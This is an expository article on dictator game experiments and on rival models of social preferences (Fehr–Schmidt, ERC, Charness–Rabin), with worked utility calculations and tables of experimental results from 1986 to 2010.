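# Efficiency, self-interest and inequity aversion in dictator games: the Charness–Rabin model and its rivals

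## What the dictator game isolates, and its first results (1986–1998)

The dictator game is an experiment in which one person, the dictator, decides how to divide some money between herself and another person, the recipient. The recipient has no say and gets whatever the dictator leaves. The two are normally strangers, and neither learns who the other was. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998) remark in *Dictator game giving* that it is, strictly speaking, hardly a game, since only one person makes a decision.

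Economists use the dictator game to find out how much people care about money that goes to somebody else. A person who cares only about her own payoff keeps everything, and many dictators do. Most give something away, though, and economists disagree about why. Charness and Rabin (2000) argue in *Social Preferences* that people give up money to raise everyone's payoffs, especially the payoff of whoever has least. Rival models assume that people dislike unequal payoffs. Both accounts fit a dictator who hands over three of her ten dollars. They predict different choices when the experimenter changes the available payoffs, so experimenters can test whether one set of preferences explains all of a person's choices.

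The dictator game derives from the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran in 1982. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, the second player cannot reject the split.

That small change matters because the threat of rejection gives even a selfish person a reason to be generous. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, wrote down the proposer's problem in the ultimatum game. She has a sum M to divide, offers X, and believes that the other player will accept with probability F(X). She picks the X that maximises

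u(M − X) · F(X),

where u is the utility of the money she keeps. Say M is $10, and she thinks an offer of $1 has a 30 percent chance of acceptance while an offer of $5 is safe. Offering $1 earns her $2.70 on average and offering $5 earns her $5, so she offers half without caring about the other player in the least. In the dictator game F(X) equals 1 whatever she offers, and the same person's best offer is zero. If a dictator gives money away, fear of rejection cannot be the reason.

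The dictator game also excludes reciprocity, which means treating others according to how they have behaved, because the recipient can do nothing. The dictator's choice should therefore reflect only distributional preferences, meaning preferences that depend only on who gets how much. However, an experimenter still writes the instructions and may see what the dictator does, and much of the early research examined whether that matters.

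### Four motives

Self-interest means caring only about one's own money payoff. Efficiency, in this literature, means the sum of everyone's payoffs. This differs from Pareto efficiency, which an outcome has when nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Inequity aversion is a dislike of differences between one's own payoff and other people's. Maximin is the wish to make the lowest payoff in the group as high as possible. These definitions are enough to see how the motives can conflict, though the formal utility functions came only with the models of 1999 and after.

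Charness and Rabin write payoffs with the recipient first and the dictator second, so (750, 375) gives the recipient 750 and the dictator 375. Suppose, in that notation, that a dictator may pick any one of these four outcomes:

| Outcome | Total | Lowest payoff | Gap | Motive that leads to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 10) | 12 | 2 | 8 | Self-interest |
| (16, 4) | 20 | 4 | 12 | Efficiency |
| (9, 6) | 15 | 6 | 3 | Maximin |
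| (5, 5) | 10 | 5 | 0 | Inequity aversion |

Here, a dictator's choice reveals the motive if there is only one. Between (9, 6) and (5, 5), the first option pays both people more, yet a dictator who cared only about avoiding a gap between the payoffs would choose (5, 5). Real people presumably have mixed motives, and a dictator who only mildly disliked the gap would take the extra money.

Most choice sets reveal little about a person's motives. Engelmann and Strobel's *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (2004) begins with an example in which person 2 decides for three people. She can pay persons 1, 2 and 3 the amounts 9, 8 and 4, or pay each of them 8. She gets 8 either way, so self-interest gives her no reason to prefer one option. If she picks the equal payments, she may dislike inequality, want the larger total (24 rather than 21),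 or want to raise the poorest person's payment from 4 to 8. An observer cannot tell from her choice which of these motives she had.

A further option could pay 11, 10 and 9. It has the largest total, the highest minimum and the most money for person 2 herself, so self-interest, efficiency and maximin all favor it. Only inequity aversion can make her choose 8, 8 and 8 instead. Choosing the equal payments therefore shows inequity aversion, but choosing 11, 10 and 9 doesn't rule it out, because two extra units for herself can easily outweigh a mild dislike of one-unit gaps on either side.

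### The first experiments

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, ran the earliest dictator game. They had already run an ultimatum game over $10 with students in British Columbia, in which between 63 and 81 percent of each group offered an even split. The smallest offer the same students said they would accept averaged between $2.00 and $2.59, so proposers had good reason to fear that a low offer would be rejected, and fairness alone may not explain the even splits.

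So the researchers removed the possibility of rejection. They asked 161 psychology students at Cornell to divide $20 with an anonymous classmate, either keeping $18 and giving $2 or taking $10 each. The even split was chosen by 122 students (76 percent).

No later experiment in the standard format comes near that figure, and there are at least two reasons to discount it. First, students could choose only between an even split and a very lopsided one, which Engelmann and Strobel (2007), in *Preferences over Income Distributions*, think is the probable cause of the high figure. Second, most choices were not paid out. Kahneman and his co-authors drew eight pairs for payment, and Bolton and colleagues put the chance of payment at about 5 percent, so the $8 a student gave up by splitting evenly amounted to about 40 cents on average.

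In a follow-up in the same class, each student chose which of two classmates to share money with, one who had split evenly in the first round or one who had taken the $18. Sharing with the even splitter paid the student $5, and sharing with the other paid $6. Of these students, 74 percent gave up the extra dollar to share with the even splitter. They were dictators too, since nobody could reject anything, but they knew how both classmates had behaved. A dictator game therefore excludes reciprocity only if the dictator also knows nothing about the recipient's past behavior.

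In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) set up the version that became standard. Dictators sat in one room and recipients in another, each pair had $5 or $10 to divide, and the dictator could choose how much to leave instead of picking from two options. The researchers ran the $5 game in April and again in September, with real money and without, and compared it with an ultimatum game. According to Bolton and colleagues, 79 percent of the dictators who had a real $10 to divide left something, 20 percent left half, and the most common gift was $3.

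Ultimatum offers were significantly higher than dictator gifts, so a taste for fairness cannot fully explain generous ultimatum offers. Some of that generosity came from fear of rejection. But fear of rejection cannot be the whole explanation either, or the dictators would have kept everything. The paid games gave the same results in April and September, and doubling the sum from $5 to $10 left the proportions given about the same, which gives some confidence in the findings. Paid and unpaid dictators gave different amounts, however, which is another reason to treat the Cornell figure with caution.

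Hoffman and colleagues doubted that the remaining gifts came from a preference. In all the earlier experiments, the experimenter knew who the dictator was, though the recipient did not. A dictator might therefore worry about looking greedy or losing her place in later paid experiments. To remove that worry, Hoffman and colleagues designed a procedure in which nobody could find out what any dictator had done.

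They recruited 15 people to one room and 14 to another, and made one of the 15 a paid monitor. The remaining 14 each took an unmarked envelope to the back of the room and opened it inside a large cardboard box. Twelve envelopes held ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper. Each dictator kept ten pieces of paper in any mixture and sealed the rest in the envelope, so that all the envelopes felt equally thick. The other two envelopes held twenty blank slips. Neither the experimenters nor a recipient who found only blank slips could therefore be sure that a dictator had kept all the money.

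Across three such sessions, with 36 dictators, two-thirds left nothing and 84 percent left nothing or $1. Two left half. One left $9, which the researchers called enigmatic and did not try to explain. They concluded that dictators give mainly because they care what others will think of them, and that the few who still gave under full anonymity were a more accurate measure of a private preference for fairness.

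That conclusion goes further than the evidence, I think most readers of the later experiments would agree, though the basic effect is real.

 

A follow-up in 1996 varied privacy across four treatments, from sealed envelopes to a version in which the experimenter opened the dictator's decision form and paid her on the spot. Offers rose as privacy decreased, according to EconPort's *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behaviors in Dictator Games*, though most differences between treatments were not significant. In a 1999 reply to other researchers, Hoffman, McCabe and Smith reported that more than 60 percent of double-blind dictators keep all the money. Engelmann and Strobel estimate in a 2007 survey that such procedures cut giving by about half.

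It is less clear that privacy is the cause. Bolton and colleagues tested the effect of the experimenter's observation directly and found none. They suspected the written instructions, which had also differed between the earlier studies. Engelmann and Strobel mention that the envelope procedure may also make dictators doubt that the recipients exist, which would give them little reason to leave money.

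Bolton and colleagues also had an earlier result of their own to explain. In 1995 Bolton and Zwick had run an impunity game, in which a dictator with $4 could either split it evenly or take an uneven split that still left the recipient something. The recipient could refuse his share of an uneven split, but only he would lose money by doing so. Each dictator played ten rounds, and in the last five every dictator took the uneven split every time, whereas 76 percent at Cornell had split evenly. The 1998 experiment suggested that dictators decide how much to give out of the money available in the whole session, with little regard for any single round. The impunity game fits this explanation rather well. The uneven splits left the recipient between $0.20 and $1.80 a round, so a dictator who took all ten of them still left $10 out of $40, a quarter of the money.

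That is close to the average in Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, which pooled more than 20,000 decisions and found that dictators give away about 28 percent of the money and that about 36 percent of them give nothing. Zhang and Ortmann's 2014 reanalysis found the results robust except for experiments that let dictators take money as well as give it, according to FORRT's *Dictator games*. The average covers procedures as different as Forsythe's and Hoffman's, so it summarises the literature more than it estimates how generous people are.

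### What a fixed sum cannot show

Charness and Rabin point out that economists have explained these same gifts in incompatible ways. James Andreoni and John Miller attribute them to something like a concern for the total payoff and for the worst-off, while Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, and separately Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels, attribute them to a dislike of unequal payoffs. More data from the same game would not settle which explanation is right, as a little algebra shows.

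When a dictator divides $10 with one other person and the smaller payoff is m, the larger is 10 − m and the gap between them is 10 − 2m. Each dollar added to the smaller payoff therefore shrinks the gap by two dollars, whoever is ahead. A dictator who wants the highest minimum payoff (maximin) and one who wants the smallest gap (inequity aversion) rank all the possible splits in the same order, with (5, 5) first. The same holds for any fixed sum split between two people, so such a game cannot separate the two motives.

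The total is $10 no matter how much the dictator gives, so her concern for efficiency does not affect how she divides the money. A gift of $3 is evidence that she is not purely self-interested, but it does not show whether she would give up a dollar of her own so that the recipient could have two.

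## Models in which people dislike unequal payoffs (1999–2000)

In 1999 and 2000 two pairs of economists published theories in which people dislike unequal payoffs. Both pairs wanted to explain much more than gifts in dictator games. By then, experimenters had found that people share money fairly in some games and act almost entirely selfishly in others, and no theory explained both.

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A theory of fairness, competition and cooperation*, began with the ultimatum game, in which a responder can reject the proposer's offer. Of the 875 offers they pooled, 71 percent were for between 40 and 50 percent of the money, and fewer than 4 percent were for less than 20 percent. High stakes had little effect on offers. In one Indonesian experiment, the sum was worth about three months' income to the participants, and 57 percent of proposers still offered between 40 and 50 percent.

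Results were very different in markets. In 1991 Alvin Roth and three colleagues ran a game in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo in which nine proposers made offers to a single responder, who could accept or reject only the highest one. Within five or six rounds the responder received the whole sum in all four cities. Yet when Roth's team ran the ordinary ultimatum game in the same cities, 70 percent of the final-round offers were between 40 and 50 percent of the sum. Competition among responders favored the proposer instead. In a 1997 experiment by Werner Güth and two colleagues, several responders competed for one proposer's offer, and by the fifth round 71 percent of them were willing to accept nothing.

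Self-interest predicts the market results well but fails badly in the ultimatum game. Altruism can explain gifts but not rejected offers, since rejecting an offer costs both players money and a person who only wishes others well would never do that.

### The utility function

Fehr and Schmidt assume that some people are purely selfish and that others also dislike inequality, whether they are behind or ahead. If a person gets x and the other player gets y, her utility is

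U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0).

A player's utility is her own payoff minus α for every dollar she is behind the other player, or minus β for every dollar she is ahead. Suppose α = 1, β = 0.25, and there is $10 to split. If she gets $7 and the other player gets $3, the gap is $4 and her utility is 7 − 0.25 × 4 = 6. If she gets the $3, her utility is 3 − 1 × 4 = −1, which is worse than the 0 she would get if both players received nothing. She would therefore reject an ultimatum offer of $3, even though rejecting it costs her money.

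Fehr and Schmidt require α to be at least as large as β, so nobody minds being ahead more than she minds being behind. Their main evidence is a 1989 study by George Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Max Bazerman, who asked people to rank pairs of payoffs for themselves and someone else. The participants strongly disliked earning less than the other person, and many also disliked earning more, but less intensely.

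They also require β to be at least 0 and below 1. A person with β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to someone poorer. A person with β = 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce her lead by a dollar, which Fehr and Schmidt find very implausible. A person with a negative β would enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe that such people exist, but leave them out because they would hardly affect the games they study. In a dictator game, such people would keep everything, as a selfish person does.

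α has no upper limit. A person who is behind will pay $1 to reduce the other player's payoff by at least (1 + α)/α dollars. With α = 4, she will pay $1 even if the richer player loses only $1.25. In Charness and Rabin's notation, β corresponds to ρ and −α to σ.

With more than two people, each person compares herself with every other player and averages the results:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − (αᵢ / (n − 1)) · Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − (βᵢ / (n − 1)) · Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

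where n is the number of players and both sums run over everyone except person i. Dividing by n − 1 stops the dislike of inequality from growing just because the group is larger. Gaps between two other people do not enter the formula, and for this reason Fehr and Schmidt call the motive self-centered.

### Why fair-minded people can look selfish

The n-person formula reconciles behavior in markets and bargaining without assuming that people's preferences change. Suppose that Roth's nine proposers compete to divide $10, and one of them has α = 4 and β = 0.6, a very strong dislike of inequality. Another proposer has already bid $9. If she lets that bid stand, she gets nothing while the responder gets $9 and the winner $1, so her utility is −(4/9) × 10, or about −4.4. If she wins with a bid a cent or so above $9, she keeps almost $1, trails the responder by about $8 and leads the eight losing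 proposers by about $1 each. Her utility is then about −3.1, which is higher, so she outbids.

The same comparison favors outbidding at any price below $10, whatever α and β are, so the offers rise until the responder has everything. Dislike of inequality affects an ultimatum responder's behavior because she can prevent inequality by rejecting the offer, which no proposer here can do on her own.

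A dictator has even more control over the outcome than an ultimatum responder, because she can equalize payoffs whenever she is willing to give up the money. The dictator game should therefore be an easy case for the theory.

### Ten dollars to divide

It turns out to be the theory's most obvious failure. Let the dictator keep x of $10, so that the recipient gets 10 − x. As long as she keeps at least half, she is ahead by 2x − 10, and her utility is

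U = x − β(2x − 10) = (1 − 2β)x + 10β.

Each dollar she gives away narrows the gap by two dollars, which is worth 2β to her. If β is below one half, she values each dollar more than the smaller gap, so she keeps all $10. If β is above one half, she gives until the payoffs are equal, because any further gift would cost her money and also put her behind. Only a dictator with β at exactly one half would be willing to give an amount in between. α makes no difference, since she never chooses to be behind.

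So the theory predicts gifts of nothing or half. But Fehr and Schmidt count about 60 percent of Forsythe's dictators as giving something in between. Andreoni and Miller's data fit the theory better, with roughly 40 percent giving nothing, 40 percent giving half and 20 percent giving something in between. Even so, Fehr and Schmidt call their own prediction "clearly refuted by the data."

Fehr and Schmidt's remedy is to drop the assumption that the dislike of inequality is proportional to the gap, which they had made only for simplicity. If each extra dollar of a dictator's lead bothers her more than the one before, she may give until the lead is tolerable and then stop. Fehr and Schmidt do not commit themselves to a formula, but one that works is a utility of x − 0.25g − g²/32, where g is the dictator's lead. Giving a dollar is then worth 0.5 + g/8 to her, which exceeds the dollar's cost until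 the lead has fallen to $4, so she gives $3 and keeps $7. A person with β above one half would still give exactly half under such a formula, so a nonlinear dislike of inequality can accommodate all three kinds of dictator.

Fehr and Schmidt add that the bend does not change their main results for the other games. But it creates a new problem when the sum changes, because the dictator in this example tolerates a lead of $4 whatever the sum. She would give $3 out of $10 but only 50 cents out of $5, whereas Forsythe's dictators gave about the same proportion of both sums. A different curve could fit that too, but the experimenter would be choosing it after seeing the gifts.

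### The assumed population

Using the theory to predict what a group will do requires knowing how common different values of α and β are. Fehr and Schmidt picked a few round values that matched ultimatum games, without estimating them statistically, and then checked whether the same values fitted other games.

Fehr and Schmidt inferred α from the offers that responders reject in ultimatum games. A responder who accepts a share s of the money, with s below one half, has utility s − α(1 − 2s). Rejecting gives a utility of zero, so the responder rejects when s is smaller than α/(1 + 2α). Someone whose minimum acceptable share is a third therefore has α = 1, and someone whose minimum is a quarter has α = 0.5. Some responders in every experiment reject offers very close to an even split, and Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 10 percent of people have α = 4 to represent them.

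They took β from offers. A proposer who knows how the values of α are distributed can work out the odds of rejection. An offer of one third gets past 90 percent of responders and leaves the proposer two thirds, so it earns a selfish proposer 60 percent of the money on average. An offer of four ninths gets past everyone but earns her only about 56 percent. She offers a third. The calculation tips toward four ninths once β exceeds about 0.235, and toward an even split once β exceeds 0.5. In actual experiments about 30 percent of offers were below 0.4, another 30 percent lay between 0.4 and an even split, and 40 percent were even splits. Fehr and Schmidt set the proportions of β to match:

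| Proportion of people | α | Smallest share accepted | β | Share offered as proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | Any positive share | 0 | 1/3 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 4/9 |
| 30% | 1 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 1/2 |
| 10% | 4 | 4/9 | 0.6 | 1/2 |

Fehr and Schmidt had evidence that α and β are positively correlated. For convenience, they also assumed that the correlation is perfect, so each row pairs one α with one β.

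The values fit several other games reasonably well. With five responders competing, for instance, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one has α = 0, which is enough to drive the offer down to zero. The most impressive match comes from a public good game in which four players decide how much money to put into a common pot. Each dollar contributed pays 40 cents to every player, so the contributor loses 60 cents. Players mostly held back when they could not punish one another, but when the same players could pay to do so, about 80 percent contributed everything. Fehr and Schmidt show that full contribution is stable if the group contains enough people who would rather contribute than get ahead of the others and who mind being behind enough to punish anyone who doesn't contribute. In their population, 61 percent of randomly drawn groups of four meet this condition.

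That 61 percent depends heavily on the exact β Fehr and Schmidt chose, though. A player prefers to contribute only if her β is at least 0.6, meaning she loses at least 60 cents' worth of utility for each dollar by which she gets ahead. The ultimatum offers show only that 40 percent of people have a β above 0.5. If Fehr and Schmidt had assigned those people a β of 0.55, their model would have predicted the same ultimatum offers, but no group would have qualified.

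In the dictator game, the table implies that 60 percent of people keep everything and 40 percent give half, for an average gift of 20 percent. In Engel's meta-analysis, far fewer people kept everything and the average gift was larger. Fehr and Schmidt admit that their comparison across games is crude. They suggest that a better test would have the same people play several games, to see whether each person's α and β stay the same. Experimenters later did this, during a dispute over whether the assumed distribution had been justified.

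### Caring about one's share

*ERC* (Bolton and Ockenfels, 2000), short for equity, reciprocity and competition, assumes that people care about their own money and their relative standing. Each person has a motivation function v(x, s), where x is her own payoff and s is her share of the total payoff. As Engelmann and Strobel summarise it, for any given x, v is highest when s equals 1/n, an equal share among n people. A person in ERC therefore needs to know only her own payoff and the total, and does not compare herself with anyone in particular.

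With two people and a fixed sum, the dictator's share determines the gap between the payoffs, so the two theories concern the same inequality. A dictator who keeps 70 percent of $10, for example, is $4 ahead. The theories differ in the shape of the dislike of inequality, which is a smooth curve in ERC and two straight lines meeting in a corner at equality in Fehr and Schmidt's basic formula.

A simple function of the ERC type is v = x − 25(s − ½)². A dictator with this function and $10 to divide gets 3.75 from keeping everything, 5 from an even split and 6 from keeping $7, which is her best choice, so she gives $3. When she keeps everything, her share is far from one half, and a small gift greatly reduces the penalty for inequality. The reduction shrinks as she approaches an even split, and beyond $3 it is no longer worth the money. Somebody who cares more about her share will stop nearer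 to half, so a population in which the strength of this motive varies produces gifts across the range from nothing to half.

Fehr and Schmidt object that such dictators never give exactly half, because they barely mind a small departure from equality. If a dictator with the function above takes ten cents more than half, she loses only a quarter of a cent's worth of satisfaction from the inequality, so she will take it as long as she wants more money. But many of Forsythe's dictators did give half, and the even split is the most common offer in most ultimatum experiments. The objection is weaker when people divide money in whole dollars. A dictator who puts a weight above 100 on her share, instead of the example's 25, would rather keep $5 than $6.

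ERC also has trouble when the sum changes. The dictator who gives $3 out of $10 would give $2 out of $5, which is 40 percent. The proportion given therefore falls as the sum rises, whereas it rose in the bent version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula. Neither formula matches Forsythe's dictators, but each theory allows many others. ERC in particular fixes so little about v that the results of a single dictator game can hardly contradict it, except for gifts of exactly half.

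Fehr and Schmidt's better objection to ERC comes from the public good game with punishment. Suppose that three players contribute everything and a fourth contributes nothing. Each contributor now earns less than the group average. Under ERC, she can raise her share by punishing anybody, since any punishment lowers the total, so she has no reason to prefer the free rider as a target. In the experiment, contributors aimed the vast majority of punishments at people who had held back. Fehr and Schmidt's formula explains this choice of target, because the free rider is the only player who earns more than she does.

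### A rich person, a poor person and a middle earner

ERC and Fehr and Schmidt's model make different predictions in some three-person games. Suppose a middle earner gets 10 whatever she does, and can either leave the other two with 20 and 0 or arrange for everyone to have 10. Her share of the total is one third either way, so ERC predicts that she is indifferent. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, the unequal split puts her 10 behind one person and 10 ahead of the other, so her utility is 10 − 5α − 5β, compared with 10 if everyone is equal. She therefore takes 10 from the richer person and gives it to the poorer one.

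The disagreement grows sharper if the tax wastes money. In one of their experiments, Engelmann and Strobel had a middle earner choose among these payoffs, in German marks:

| | Rich person | Middle earner | Poor person | Total | Middle earner's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 21 | 12 | 3 | 36 | 33% |
| Moderate tax | 17 | 12 | 4 | 33 | 36% |
| Heavy tax | 13 | 12 | 5 | 30 | 40% |

The heavy tax takes 8 marks from the rich person and only 2 of them reach the poor one, but the middle earner in Fehr and Schmidt's model still prefers it. Without a tax she is 9 marks behind the rich person and 9 ahead of the poor one, so her utility is 12 − 4.5α − 4.5β. With the heavy tax she is 1 behind and 7 ahead, and her utility is 12 − 0.5α − 3.5β. The tax raises her utility by 4α + β, which is positive if she minds inequality at all.

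ERC predicts that she will refuse any tax, even though it would help the poor person. Her share of the total is already exactly one third, and a tax would shrink the total and so raise her share above that. This is a strange reason to refuse, but a person who cared about efficiency would also refuse the tax, and a person with maximin preferences would choose the heavy one. People's choices here are therefore evidence about efficiency and maximin preferences as well as the two theories.

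Fehr and Schmidt's formula and ERC make the same prediction when a dictator starts out with as much money as the recipient, so one result can contradict both. In *Direct Tests of Individual Preferences for Efficiency and Equity*, Cox and Sadiraj (2010) gave the dictator and recipient $15 each, including a $5 show-up fee, and let the dictator send up to $10. The experimenters tripled whatever she sent. Sending $1 would leave her with $14 and the recipient with $18, so she would lose money and fall behind. Both theories therefore predict that she sends nothing, however much she dislikes inequality.

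Of the 30 dictators, 19 sent something, although the procedure hid each person's choice even from the experimenters. The average transfer was $3.60, which left dictators with $11.40 and recipients with $25.80. The other 11 sent nothing, as a selfish person would, so their choices are no evidence of inequity aversion. The sample is small, but 19 people gave up money to create a gap that they should dislike under both theories. A concern for efficiency, which Charness and Rabin contrast with what they call difference aversion, would explain such gifts, because the recipient gains three dollars for each one the dictator gives up.

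## Charness and Rabin's model and their seven dictator games (2002)

Cox and Sadiraj's dictators could make a gift that left them poorer than the recipient. Most of the games that inspired the inequity-aversion models did not allow this. In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), Charness and Rabin argue that this limitation made the models look better than they are.

Charness and Rabin's criticism starts with the ultimatum game. A responder who rejects 200 when the proposer would get 800 closes a gap of 600, so inequity aversion can explain her choice. But she may also want to get back at the proposer for a stingy offer, and the game can't separate these motives. It also gives her no way to hurt the proposer that would widen the gap, so we can't learn whether she would do that too.

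Charness and Rabin also argue that the standard games let people make an efficient sacrifice to help others only where it reduced inequality and nobody had given them a reason to retaliate. Anyone who departed from self-interest in those games could do so only in the direction that inequity-aversion models predict, so the models would have fitted well even if hardly anyone cared about inequality.

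Charness and Rabin designed 29 small games with a wider range of options. In some, a person can give up money to raise the total payoff, even though this puts her further behind. In others, she can destroy money to make payoffs more equal when nobody has wronged her. Seven are two-person dictator games, which provide the cleanest evidence in the paper because they leave out reciprocity.

### Two weights

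The model has one weight for a dictator who is ahead and another for a dictator who is behind. If she gets x and the recipient gets y, her utility is

U = (1 − ρ)x + ρy when x is at least y,

U = (1 − σ)x + σy when x is at most y.

A dictator with ρ = 0.4 who is ahead puts a weight of 0.6 on her own payoff and 0.4 on the recipient's. She will give up a dollar if the recipient gains more than $1.50 from it, provided she stays ahead. A negative weight on the recipient's payoff means she would like the recipient to have less.

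Fehr and Schmidt's formula has the same shape, since x − β(x − y) equals (1 − β)x + βy and x − α(y − x) equals (1 + α)x − αy. That is why ρ = β and σ = −α, and why the rival theories differ only in the values they allow:

| Preferences | Weight when ahead (ρ) | Weight when behind (σ) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0 | 0 |
| Competitive | Negative | Negative, and at least as strongly |
| Inequity aversion | Between 0 and 1 | Negative |
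| Social-welfare | Between 0 and 1 | Positive, but no larger than ρ |

A competitive person always wants to beat the other player. An inequity-averse person wants to help someone poorer than themselves and hurt someone richer. A person with social-welfare preferences wants to help both, but wants to help the poorer one more. Charness and Rabin treat self-interest as a borderline case of these three types.

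Charness and Rabin allow a wider range of parameters for inequity aversion than Fehr and Schmidt, who also require α to be at least as large as β. In Charness and Rabin's notation, this means σ must be at least as far below zero as ρ is above it. The difference matters in one of the seven games.

Social-welfare preferences come from a formula that applies to any number of people. Person i gets πᵢ, and her utility is

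Vᵢ = (1 − λ)πᵢ + λ[δ · (lowest payoff) + (1 − δ) · (sum of all payoffs)],

where λ is the weight she puts on the good of the group, as opposed to her own payoff, and δ is how far she judges that good by the worst-off person instead of the total. With λ = 0 she is selfish. With λ = 1 and δ = 1 she cares only about maximin, and with λ = 1 and δ = 0 only about efficiency.

With two people, the lowest payoff is the recipient's when the dictator is ahead and her own when she is behind. Putting each case into the formula, and rescaling so that the weights on the two payoffs add up to 1, gives

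ρ = λ / (1 + λ(1 − δ)) and σ = λ(1 − δ) / (1 + λ(1 − δ)).

A dictator with λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.5 has ρ = 0.4 and σ = 0.2. If she put more weight on the worst-off person (a higher δ), ρ would rise and σ would fall. At δ = 1, σ is zero, because when the other person is richer, the dictator is the worst-off, and helping the other person does nothing for her.

Charness and Rabin also wanted to cover games in which the other player moves first. In the simple version, a third parameter, θ, lowers both ρ and σ when the other player has misbehaved. A fuller version in their appendix gives every other player m a demerit score dₘ between 0 and 1:

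Uᵢ = (1 − λ)πᵢ + λ[δ · min{πᵢ, min(πₘ + b·dₘ)} + (1 − δ)(πᵢ + Σ max(1 − k·dₘ, 0)·πₘ) − f · Σ dₘπₘ].

A player earns demerits if his actions imply a λ below λ*, the weight that others think a decent person puts on the good of the group. The parameter b makes others count a player with demerits as richer than he is, so they may no longer see him as the worst-off. The parameter k reduces the weight of his payoff in the total they care about, and f makes them want to lower his payoff. The recipient in a dictator game makes no choices, so he earns no demerits and only λ and δ affect the dictator's choice.

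### How they ran the games

Charness and Rabin ran 14 sessions with 467 people, who made 1,697 decisions. In October and November 1998, 319 people took part at the Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, mostly undergraduates in economics or business. In February and March 1999, another 148 took part at Berkeley, from a broader range of academic fields. A hundred units of laboratory money were worth about 70 cents in Barcelona and a dollar in Berkeley. Including the show-up fee, participants earned an average of around $9 in Barcelona and $16 in Berkeley.

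Participants sat in two groups on opposite sides of a large room, and the experimenters wrote the possible outcomes on a blackboard before each game. Everyone played each game twice, once in each role, with a different anonymous partner each time. At the end, a public random draw picked which outcomes would be paid, such as two out of eight in Berkeley.

Every dictator therefore knew that she would also be a recipient in the same game. In the choice between (400, 400) and (750, 375), each participant would earn 400 per play if everyone chose equal payoffs and an average of 562.50 if everyone chose the other option. No dictator could bring about the second outcome alone, but she may have found it easier to be generous knowing that a stranger would decide her own payoff. Charness and Rabin admit that switching roles may make their results hard to compare with other people's, though they doubt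 that it mattered much.

### What each choice requires

The table below lists the recipient's payoff first and the dictator's second. The second option always gives the recipient more, and the last column shows the weights at which a dictator prefers that option.

| City | Dictators | First option | Second option | Chose the second | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 26 | (400, 400) | (750, 400) | 69% | σ > 0 |
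| Barcelona | 48 | (400, 400) | (750, 375) | 48% | σ > 1/15 |
| Berkeley | 32 | (400, 400) | (750, 375) | 50% | σ > 1/15 |
| Berkeley | 36 | (0, 0) | (800, 200) | 100% | σ > −1/3 |
| Barcelona | 36 | (300, 600) | (700, 500) | 33% | 3ρ + 2σ > 1 |
| Berkeley | 22 | (200, 700) | (600, 600) | 73% | ρ > 0.2 |
| Berkeley | 32 | (0, 800) | (400, 400) | 22% | ρ > 0.5 |

In the first game the dictator gets 400 whatever she does, so she can give the recipient another 350 for free. Eight of the 26 dictators refused. Charness and Rabin regard this as their strongest evidence for inequity aversion, but they add that inequity aversion is most likely to appear when it costs the dictator nothing, and that some of the eight may have been competitive.

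In the next two games, the same gift of 350 costs the dictator 25. Her utility is 400 from the equal payoffs and (1 − σ) · 375 + σ · 750 = 375 + 375σ from the unequal ones, so she gives only if σ is above 1/15. In each city, about half of the dictators gave. An inequity-averse person would never do this, because she would be paying to end up with less than the recipient. But dictators in Barcelona gave up only about 17 cents so that the recipient could have almost $2.50 more, which takes only a slight concern for efficiency.

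The dictators who kept the equal payoffs could have had several reasons, including maximin. Charness and Rabin tried to isolate that motive by having a third person choose between (400, 400) and (750, 375) for two others, while her own payment was a fixed amount that she did not know. In this game, 46 percent still chose (400, 400). So a good part of the refusals in the two-person game may have come from concern for the lowest payoff, or from a general dislike of inequality between people, rather than from greed. When the unequal option was (1200, 0), only 18 percent chose it, although its total was much larger.

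The fourth game gives the dictator the same choice as an ultimatum responder facing a stingy offer, but without anyone having made an offer. The dictator can take 200 and leave the recipient 800, or leave both with nothing. A dictator prefers (0, 0) only if σ is below −1/3, which means an α above 1/3. In the population that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, 70 percent of people have an α of at least 0.5, so about 25 of the 36 dictators should have chosen (0, 0), but none did.

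Charness and Rabin call their experiments limited evidence that responders reject stingy offers purely out of anger, because the participants seem to have been unusually forgiving. When the other player had first turned down an equal split, only 6 of 58 people chose (0, 0), far fewer than usually reject such offers.

In the last two games the dictator starts out ahead. Choosing (200, 700) gives her 700 − 500ρ and choosing (600, 600) gives her 600, so she equalizes if ρ is above 0.2. Choosing (0, 800) gives her 800 − 800ρ, so she prefers (400, 400) only if ρ is above 0.5. If the groups in these two games were alike, about a quarter of people have a ρ below 0.2, about a fifth have one above 0.5, and half are in between. Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population fits the first of these games well, implying that 70 percent would equalize. Charness and Rabin grant that inequity aversion explains well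 why people who are ahead make sacrifices.

### An impossible choice

The fifth game is different because the dictator's gift moves her from ahead to behind. She has to prefer 500 + 200σ to 600 − 300ρ, which requires 3ρ + 2σ to be above 1. In Fehr and Schmidt's notation, the requirement is

3β − 2α > 1.

Since their model requires α ≥ β, the left side is at most 3β − 2β = β, which they assume is below 1. No permitted values of α and β satisfy the requirement, yet 12 of 36 dictators chose (700, 500).

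Nobody in Fehr and Schmidt's model would make the gift, because the dictator would give up 100 to narrow the gap by only 100, from 300 to 200, and would end up behind the recipient. A dictator who cares about the total might make it, because the recipient gains 400 for the 100 she gives up.

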